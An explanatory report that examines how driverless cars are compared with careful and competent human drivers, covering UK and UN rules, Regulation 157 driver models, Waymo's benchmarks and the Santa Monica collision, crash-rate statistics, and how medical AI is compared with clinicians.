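The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, the transport technology association, supported the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December, and it may have become less enthusiastic. *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) cites reports from July that the team around Andy Burnham, now prime minister, was more sceptical of automated vehicles than Keir Starmer's had been, partly because of the effect on taxi drivers. The British company Wayve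 has begun carrying robotaxi passengers in London, with a safety driver in the car.

### How the public understood it

The Department for Transport's six workshops included 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 45% weren't sure. Afterwards, 73% thought it was reasonable.

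Much of that change seems to have come from how the organisers explained the term. Participants found it vague at first, but accepted it once they understood it as better than average driving. The organisers illustrated this with a graph running from dangerous driving up to a careful and competent "golden standard". The workshop report also recommends describing the benchmark as the standard of only the very best drivers. But British law already holds every driver to the careful and competent standard, so the 73% endorsed a stricter standard than the legal minimum.

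Participants also had high expectations when they looked at scenarios of specific road incidents, and often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. A regulator who approves a car that formally meets the standard should therefore expect people to feel misled the first time it hits someone, even if few drivers could have done better.

Some participants did not demand perfection from automated cars. One pointed out that society doesn't ban every human driver who has an accident, and thought automated cars should get the same leniency. Some rural drivers worried that a car that followed the Highway Code rigidly would frustrate the people behind it and make them drive worse. This is also a problem for the draft principles, because a car that obeys every rule strictly may not behave as other drivers expect.

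When the organisers asked what evidence of safety they would trust most, only 11 of the 84 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human. Independent certification got 35 votes, and real-world crash and injury data got 16. Participants distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers, which matters because manufacturers have built some of the most detailed models of human drivers.

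### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a regulation for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, as Britain's do. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Britain, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States among the supporters.

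The regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It would then enter into force around the end of January 2027.

Its wording is close to Britain's. An automated driving system must provide at least the level of safety of a "competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". Under proposed guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They can compare the car with a reference driver, show that it has the right behaviours, or combine approaches. The guidance does not presume that any one approach is better.

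The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation likewise has no single performance threshold. The regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

This flexibility lets the rules cover vehicles as different as a motorway lorry and a city taxi. It also means that two manufacturers could both claim to match a competent and careful driver while defining that driver differently. An approval authority therefore has to examine each manufacturer's definition as closely as it examines the car.

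### A driver made of equations

An older and narrower UN rule, Regulation 157, is much more specific. It applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway lane. Among other things, it covers cut-ins, where a slower car in the next lane moves in front. Some cut-ins are so sudden that nobody could avoid a crash, and failing an automated car for those would be unfair. An annex therefore contains two driver models that manufacturers and authorities can use to judge which crashes a competent and careful human could have prevented.

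The first model works as follows:

1. The simulated driver notices the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.
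4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, and stays there.

Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (about 22 mph) faster than the car that cuts in, which keeps a steady speed. During the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. While the brakes build up, it shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. Full braking takes up another 7.7² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 metres, so the model needs a gap of about 21 metres.

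If the gap is 25 metres when the modelled driver notices the cut-in, the driver avoids the crash, so an automated car should avoid it too. If the gap is 20 metres, the modelled driver hits the other car at nearly 4 metres per second. That crash counts as unpreventable, so an automated car that has the same crash still matches the human.

The verdict is sensitive to the delay. The table shows the gap the model needs at several closing speeds, and the gap it would need if it started braking half a second sooner.

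| Closing speed | Gap needed by the model | Gap needed if braking starts 0.5 s sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 9 m | 6 m |
| 10 m/s | 21 m | 16 m |
| 15 m/s | 36 m | 29 m |
| 20 m/s | 55 m | 45 m |

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of between 16 and 21 metres, the quicker driver could prevent a crash, but an automated car that crashed would be excused under the regulation's model.

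The second model uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of fixed thresholds. It predicts the paths of both cars, checks whether they might conflict sideways and lengthways, and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how far the car is from driving defensively, and the other how close it is to an imminent crash. If only the first score is above zero, the model brakes gently, in proportion to the score, up to 4 metres per second squared. If the second is above zero too, it can brake at up to 6. It never brakes as hard as the first model, but it can start braking while the other car is still in its own lane.

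### The models against real people

The regulation doesn't give the source of the first model's figures, though Japan's association of car manufacturers has published some background. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models against what drivers did in real near-crashes. Their data came from an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on their usual journeys over two years.

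The researchers started with 685 dangerous cut-ins and reviewed 209 of them. They removed those where the driver had steered away, since the models can only brake, and those where distraction had contributed. Further exclusions, mostly for poor data and mild conflicts, left 38. For each, they reconstructed both cars' movements from video, then deleted the driver's reaction so that the car carried on at a constant speed. They ran this altered scene three times, once with each model in control and once with nobody reacting.

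| Who was driving | Reacted in | Typical start of braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 38 of 38 | – | 0 |
| First model | 34 of 38 | 0.5 s later than the person | 3 |
| Fuzzy-logic model | 38 of 38 | 0.7 s earlier than the person | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 of 38 | – | 24 |

The timings are medians, and the first model's median covers only the 34 events in which it reacted. In its three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. People react sooner to a car that swerves across than to one that drifts over, but this model waits 1.15 seconds in both cases and starts counting only once the car has moved far enough from the centre of its lane.

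Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not a competent and careful driver. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because the final sample contained only near-crashes, so none of them could have crashed. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so the bias is minor. The timing is harder to interpret. The researchers treated a person as reacting once the car was slowing at 0.2 metres per second squared, which can happen when someone eases off the accelerator. Some of the model's half-second lag may therefore be time people spent coasting before they braked, though that wouldn't explain the model's three crashes.

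Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and all of them had got into a situation that needed sudden braking. The researchers think they were closer to average drivers than to careful and competent ones, and may have been worse than average. This makes the first model look worse, because a model of a careful and competent driver should have reacted before them.

The fuzzy-logic model sometimes braked for no good reason. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the person did, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. An earlier study of ordinary motorway traffic also found that it braked for cars that never left their lane.

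These errors have opposite effects on approval. If the model reacts too late, automated cars can pass despite crashes that a person would have avoided. If it reacts too early, the test can become unreasonably strict. Suppose a car in the next lane wobbles slightly, settles, and two seconds later swerves across. The fuzzy-logic model has already slowed because of the wobble, so it avoids the crash, and the crash counts as preventable. A careful person would have ignored the wobble and might have hit the car.

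Being too strict is probably the less harmful mistake, but it still does harm if manufacturers respond by building cars that brake whenever another car wobbles. Olleja and colleagues want the models to account for urgency, for example by using the other car's sideways speed, and want regulators to check the models against both near-crashes and crashes.

Another option is to derive the driver model from data instead of writing rules. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that rule-based models can handle only one to three other road users at a time, and proposes training a large model on recordings of human driving. Such a model could handle busier scenes, but it will also copy the recorded drivers' bad habits. To get a careful and competent driver, someone would first have to decide which of the recorded drivers met that standard.

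### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo already uses a driver model that allows for urgency. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with this driver in situations that could lead to a crash.

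The model's main ingredient is its response time, which engineers fitted to data on people who had their eyes on the road at the time of a conflict. It follows a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and slope of 0.5, a driver responds in 0.6 seconds if a pedestrian runs out and the danger is obvious within 0.2 seconds. If a car takes 2 seconds to drift across, the driver responds in 1.5 seconds. The first model in Regulation 157 would give a response time of 1.15 seconds in both cases.

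Waymo can make the comparison stricter by lowering the intercept, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of the population. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles, so its software has to beat a quicker human in those conflicts. Waymo justifies its choice of intercept by the level of risk it considers acceptable, so NIEON is partly a description of attentive people and partly a safety target that Waymo has set for itself.

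That is sensible for an internal test, but it is a reason for caution when the company cites the model in public. Newer research of this kind also has close ties to the company. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents another model of how people avoid crashes, had four authors employed by Waymo, which also partly funded the university involved. Carmakers may be the only organisations with enough data and money to do this work, and publishing it lets others check it. Still, outsiders should do the checking, as Olleja and colleagues did for the UN models.

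### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

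Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post from the following days, defended the car by comparing it with a human driver. The software had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed the car to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so if the model is right, the human would have hit her with more than five times as much energy.

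In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman, the safety researcher whose liability proposal also uses an attentive human driver, rejects the comparison. He points out that Waymo's imaginary human takes over at the moment the girl comes into view, so the calculation leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. It was morning drop-off, and there were other children, a crossing guard, and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver expects a child to run out in such a place and slows down before seeing one.

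A rough calculation suggests that approach speed could decide whether an attentive driver hit the girl. Suppose the driver takes 0.8 seconds to react and then brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared. If they approached at 17 mph and hit her at 14 mph, she must have come into view about 7.3 metres ahead. From 13 mph, the same driver would have stopped in 6.9 metres, before reaching her. Repeating the calculation with a reaction time of 0.6 or 1 second, the driver still stops in time from 13 mph. Waymo's software, which reacted faster, needed only about another half a metre to stop. On the same assumptions, it would have stopped in time from 15 mph.

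So Waymo's counterfactual favours its car, because it gives the human the car's speed and changes only the reaction. A human driving slightly slower, with ordinary reflexes, does better than the Waymo did. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, rightly describes Koopman's careful driver as a stronger standard than NIEON, the attentive driver. The two also measure different abilities, since NIEON measures how well a driver responds to an emergency and Koopman's standard partly measures how well a driver avoids one.

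Koopman's case is less complete on how slowly a careful person would have driven. He contrasts the careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", though he acknowledges that outsiders didn't know whether the car had adapted to the scene. According to the later NTSB account, the limit at that spot was 25 mph and the car was going 17. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and children were no less likely to run out past the sign. Many good drivers may also pass that school at 17 mph every morning, though it is easy to say in hindsight that 13 would have been right.

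The federal vehicle safety regulator opened its own investigation five days after the collision. According to Koopman, the investigation's stated purpose is to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The British draft principles would raise much the same question, because they require vehicles to predict hazards and take particular care around children. A car could pass every test that compares it with an attentive driver and still fail to meet these requirements.

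Researchers could measure the speed a careful driver would choose by asking a few dozen people to drive past a school at drop-off time, without telling them why. These drivers could meet the standard of the Dutch authority's reference human, who is good enough to train as a driving examiner. The results would give regulators evidence of how careful drivers behave before a child appears, which neither Waymo's model nor the two models in Regulation 157 can provide.

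## Do driverless cars crash less than people would on the same roads?

One collision, such as the one in Santa Monica, cannot show whether Waymo's cars hit people more or less often than human drivers do. That comparison requires crash rates for both, and the result depends on which crashes researchers count, how closely they match the streets driven, and how they adjust for crashes that people never report.

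Waymo's driverless cars crash less than people do on city streets, according to several methods of comparison. The size of the difference is much less certain. Other companies have published too little data for the same comparisons, and deaths are too rare to firmly establish whether any company's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

### Which crashes to count

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and removing the repeats left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents away from public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two incidents with no usable description, which left 736.

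Most of these crashes were still too minor to compare with human crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a set amount, and many don't report even those. So for each crash, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene.

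They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of those there was no human driver in the car. The treatment of the "maybe" group matters a great deal, as these calculations from the study's figures for driverless Waymo cars show:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
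|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All reports | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to the police. But anyone who divided the cleaned-up federal count by Waymo's mileage would get this result. Including the "maybe" crashes is the cautious choice that Scanlon and colleagues recommend in their RAVE checklist.

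Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against any police involvement noted in the reports. They found it in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes, and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. That conclusion is doubtful because 16% of the large "no" group is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. But officers may be quicker to attend when a robotaxi is involved, and they don't always file a crash report. Even raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would leave its rate 64% below the human one.

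Reading every description by hand won't be practical as fleets grow. Jang gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a similar task with written rules. It classified 27% of a comparable set of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%. However, when Jang edited details the model was supposed to ignore under the rules, such as the operator's name, its answer changed in 18% of cases.

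Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers also have to count the same unit. Waymo's safety data page gives the national figures for 2022, when police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet that crashed as often as people do would look nearly 80% worse than them if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

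### Crashes that nobody reports

American drivers fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of the study. Some don't report them because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Comparisons that don't adjust for unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are.

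Teoh and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing the minor crashes from the automated side. Another solution is to count only outcomes that are hard to hide, such as airbag deployments, but this leaves fewer crashes to analyse. A third is to add the missing human crashes back in:

corrected rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

Waymo adjusts its human injury benchmark for crashes that go unreported. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are unreported, so it divides the reported rate by 0.68, which multiplies it by 1.47. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city. It also says the uncertainty in the estimate is hard to calculate, so its confidence intervals for injuries are too narrow.

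### Finding the same roads

The human crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study covers whole urban areas. For San Francisco, that includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's cars had 25 reportable crashes there in 16 million miles, which is the rate reported earlier as 35% below the human one. The formula in the first section gives a 95% interval of 4% to 56% lower.

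Waymo instead uses county data, weighted toward the parts of a county where its cars drive most. The resulting human benchmarks can be compared with those of Teoh and colleagues. The middle column of this table applies the correction for unreported crashes to their figures.

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's human benchmark |
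|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction is enough to explain the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high after the correction. The most likely reason is geography. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that when the company's San Francisco service opened commercially, the cars moved into denser districts, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% higher than the county's. That explains only part of the gap, and the difference between the dense city and the wider bay area may explain much of the rest. The official mileage may also be wrong, since the figure for the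 San Francisco area jumped by more than a quarter in 2024.

The choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance variation does. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco up to June 2026. This is 90% below Waymo's human benchmark, 64% below the corrected figure in the middle column, and 47% below the uncorrected one. The 47% figure understates the difference, because Waymo's count includes injuries that a human driver might never have reported. Waymo's benchmark comes closest to representing human drivers on the same streets, but it relies on the most modelling, so an independent team should try to reproduce it.

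The available mileage data can't be used to correct for some differences between Waymo's driving conditions and people's. In Teoh and colleagues' study, at least 37% of the human crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 45 mph or more, compared with 6% of Waymo's. Crashes on faster roads tend to cause worse injuries, so this difference probably makes Waymo look safer on severe crashes. Driving at night has the opposite effect, because crash rates are generally higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

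Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but this came from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The interval around the estimate runs from about a quarter of the human rate to four times as high, so the Austin result gives almost no evidence about whether the cars drove better or worse than people.

### What larger counts add

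Waymo has since driven much further. These are its figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

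The last row reflects about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Even with so few crashes, the approximate interval runs from 84% to 98% lower. But Waymo classifies an injury as serious only after obtaining the police report, and records a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If three such cases later proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

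The reduction varies greatly by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The study is peer-reviewed, but Waymo's own researchers wrote it. The newer figures show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 intersection injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, where it predicts 169.

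Rear-end crashes have fallen less than other kinds and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because even a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examined 78 crashes involving driverless cars, reported between August 2025 and March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It found that serious mistakes by other drivers had played a part in many of them.

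Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because people outside the company file them. The study mentioned earlier, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for harm they blame on the insured car. Its results are based on nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Liability claims usually depend on fault, so they come closer to measuring bad driving than a count of all crashes does.

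The reported 92% reduction in injury claims is based on only two claims, and its interval runs from about 68% to 98%. The study's comparison with newer human-driven cars (model years 2018 to 2021) is more useful because it suggests that modern brakes and driver aids explain little of Waymo's advantage.

### Empty cars

Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate without making its driving any better. Jang measured this effect by comparing the share of crashes that injured someone, which was 0.656 for human drivers and 0.281 for driverless cars, a gap of 0.375. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share rose to 0.438 and the gap shrank to 0.218, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. Jang's calculation leaves out how often the cars crash, so the 42% figure doesn't apply to Waymo's overall safety advantage.

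The effect on the injury rate looks smaller. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 15 of the 33 occupied cars were in crashes that caused or may have caused an injury, compared with six of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Raising the driverless cars' injury rate by the same proportion shrinks the 81% reduction to about 74%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and cars carrying passengers may also take different routes from cars on their way to pick someone up.

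Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, such as pedestrians and people in other cars. It also says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down 82%, the same as crashes with injuries. The airbag argument is better because empty seats don't affect that figure.

Waymo also plays down the risk that robotaxis will add traffic. It says its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes. This calculation is wrong because the threshold depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. If they crash 80% less per mile and replace a million miles of human driving, they could drive five million miles before having as many crashes, which is more than Waymo's calculation allows. But if their passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed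 at home, the robotaxis replace no driving, and any crashes they have are additional.

### Trusting the company's figures

Waymo supplies both the crash descriptions and the mileage. The federal regulator can investigate if crash reports seem to be missing. A company might manage to leave out a scrape, but concealing a crash that sent another driver to hospital would be much harder. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. If it overstated the mileage by 10%, the true reduction would be 65% instead of 68%. For there to be no reduction, it would have had to overstate the mileage more than threefold.

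The companies' descriptions are a weaker source for deciding who caused a crash. Jang found 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. An AI model that read only the descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of them. Teoh and colleagues relied on these descriptions to judge whether the Waymo car was the main contributor, so those judgements deserve less confidence than the crash rate.

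Police reports offer a partial check. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes how a local television station, Arizona's Family, spent six months collecting police reports on Waymo crashes around Phoenix. Officers judged the Waymo not at fault in 87% of 71 crashes and blamed it in the rest. The officers didn't work for Waymo, though they may have relied partly on its video.

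### When the driver keeps changing

A software update can change how every car in a fleet drives at once, while a person's driving changes slowly. Waymo's figures combine all its versions, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* notes that any one version has driven few miles in any one city. Waymo argues that smaller samples would make real differences harder to detect, and that researchers studying other safety technology commonly pool versions and even manufacturers.

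Pooling is reasonable for judging past performance, but it would be slow to reveal a bad update. Suppose an update had made Waymo's cars have injury crashes as often as human drivers do over the last 20 million of their 271 million miles. The cars would have had about 75 injury crashes in those miles instead of 13, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from about 82% to 76%.

The published record shows no sign of this so far. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 170 million miles in March, and the same reduction over 220 million miles in June and again over 271 million. Waymo could make a better test possible by publishing separate figures for each quarter alongside the totals.

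### Companies that publish no mileage

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that has published enough data for a rigorous comparison, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They work for Waymo, but the Institute also had to limit its comparison to that company. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes in the Institute's sample, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether that record is better or worse than Waymo's 64.

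The driverless cars available for comparison may be safer than driverless cars as a whole, because a company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage and is less likely to stay in business. Cruise, for example, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Jang assessed one aspect of driving, rear-end crashes, without using mileage. An ordinary rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group strike as often as they are struck. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, Jang found that the automated car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. The ratio was similar when Waymo was excluded, but there were so few crashes that the interval ran from zero to nearly one strike for every two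 times struck.

The method assumes that cars get struck from behind in proportion to how far they drive. If automated cars brake abruptly and get hit more often, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Waymo's mileage makes it possible to check the ratio against a rate per mile. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo cars struck another vehicle from behind twice and were struck 13 times, which gives a ratio of 0.15. Measured by miles, they struck other vehicles at 0.09 times the human rate. The ratio therefore made Waymo look slightly worse, but Waymo cars struck another vehicle only twice, so the difference could easily be chance, and another operator's cars might brake differently.

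Tesla's safety reports show why a mileage figure alone isn't enough. For years, Tesla compared the distance driven per crash using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with an average for all American driving. Critics objected that drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Teslas were also newer than the average car. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure included milder ones. A human was also supervising Autopilot, so the results reflected the performance of the person and the system together.

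A driverless system can have a lower average crash rate than people just because it drives more on safer roads. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 on other roads, and drive equally on both, for an average of 2.5. A system with the same two rates that drives 90% of its miles on highways would average 1.3, which is 48% lower, even though it is no safer than people on either kind of road.

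Reporting miles per crash also confuses readers, because the same gain in miles can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 miles per crash to 500,000 halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while going from 750,000 to a million reduces it by a quarter. In their checklist, Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting crashes per mile.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

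People cause or suffer very few deaths per mile, so even a large fleet can go a long time without one by luck. If driverless cars had fatal crashes at the human rate H, they would be expected to have H × m of them in m miles. The chance of having none at all would be

e^(−H × m).

If human drivers have H deaths per mile, a fleet with the same death rate has about a 5% chance of driving 3 ÷ H miles without a death. A fleet with no deaths therefore has to drive about that far to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than the human one. In 2024 the United States had 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles.

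A safer fleet could easily fail this test. If its cars were half as deadly as human drivers, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. It would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

The national rate is also a poor match for a robotaxi. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. On the city streets in Teoh and colleagues' study, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This higher rate lowers the mileage needed, while each fatal crash in the fleet's record raises it:

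| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 646 million | 352 million |

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. But at the human rate, the expected number would have been only about one, and the chance of having none would have been 33%.

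*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's count, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026 and says their causes remain unproven. The first, in San Francisco in January 2025, was described by NBC Bay Area as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The others were in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 and in Dallas in August 2026. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that Waymo was not to blame for the Dallas crash. Crashes that weren't Waymo's fault still belong in the comparison, because the human rate also includes drivers who weren't at fault.

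Only the first two happened in the places and period that Waymo's 271 million miles cover. At the rate from Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it. At the national figure of 1.2, the expected number of deaths is only about three, so two would be unremarkable.

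Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It points instead to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results and the low rate of serious injuries make it likely that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. They don't prove it, because the simulations are Waymo's own and severe crashes can have different causes from fatal ones.

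Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026. At that pace it would have passed 285 million miles in July, which would be enough using the higher human rate, provided it had no further fatal crashes in those areas. But a company that checks every few million miles and announces the first favourable result has more than a 5% chance of getting one by luck. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend that companies publish their human benchmarks in advance and justify the periods they report on, which would make it harder to choose a convenient moment.

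## What should a medical AI be compared with?

Researchers who compare robotaxis with human drivers have to adjust for differences in streets, hours and vehicles. Medical researchers can often avoid this by randomly assigning patients to care with or without an AI. In a large trial, the two groups will be alike in almost every other respect, so the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the AI. The care the control group gets is called the comparator.

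Most claims that an AI outperforms doctors come from cheaper studies, however. There are three common designs:

- Stored cases: researchers give old scans or case notes to an AI and to clinicians, who work separately, and compare their answers.
- Reader studies: clinicians judge the same cases with and without help from the AI.
- Randomised trials of care: researchers follow patients who get care with or without the AI.

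Researchers can use stored cases to test whether an AI detects something that doctors overlooked. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose breast cancer was diagnosed between screenings. Two radiologists then assessed whether the AI had marked the right place. A study like this can't show whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark. Because all 429 women had cancer, it also can't show how many healthy women the AI would have wrongly flagged.

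A reader study measures what the AI adds to a clinician's work. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives an example where AI raised radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, from 83% to 86%. It also raised their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, from 77% to 79%, and reading took about the same time. But these radiologists raised false alarms for more than a fifth of the healthy women, compared with about 1.5% in real Swedish screening. Clinicians may read differently in reader studies because the studies usually include far more cancers than a normal day's work and the answers don't affect anyone's treatment.

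Reader studies can make the human baseline too low. According to *ESR Essentials*, AI did better than radiologists in reader studies of ordinary mammograms, but about as well when researchers compared it with the readings radiologists had made in actual screening. The second comparison may be biased in the radiologists' favor, since doctors are more likely to confirm a cancer that a radiologist has already spotted.

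A randomised trial avoids both problems because it measures what happens to patients. But it tests a whole way of working, so it can't show how good the AI is by itself. It is also slow, and doctors may be using newer software by the time the results come out.

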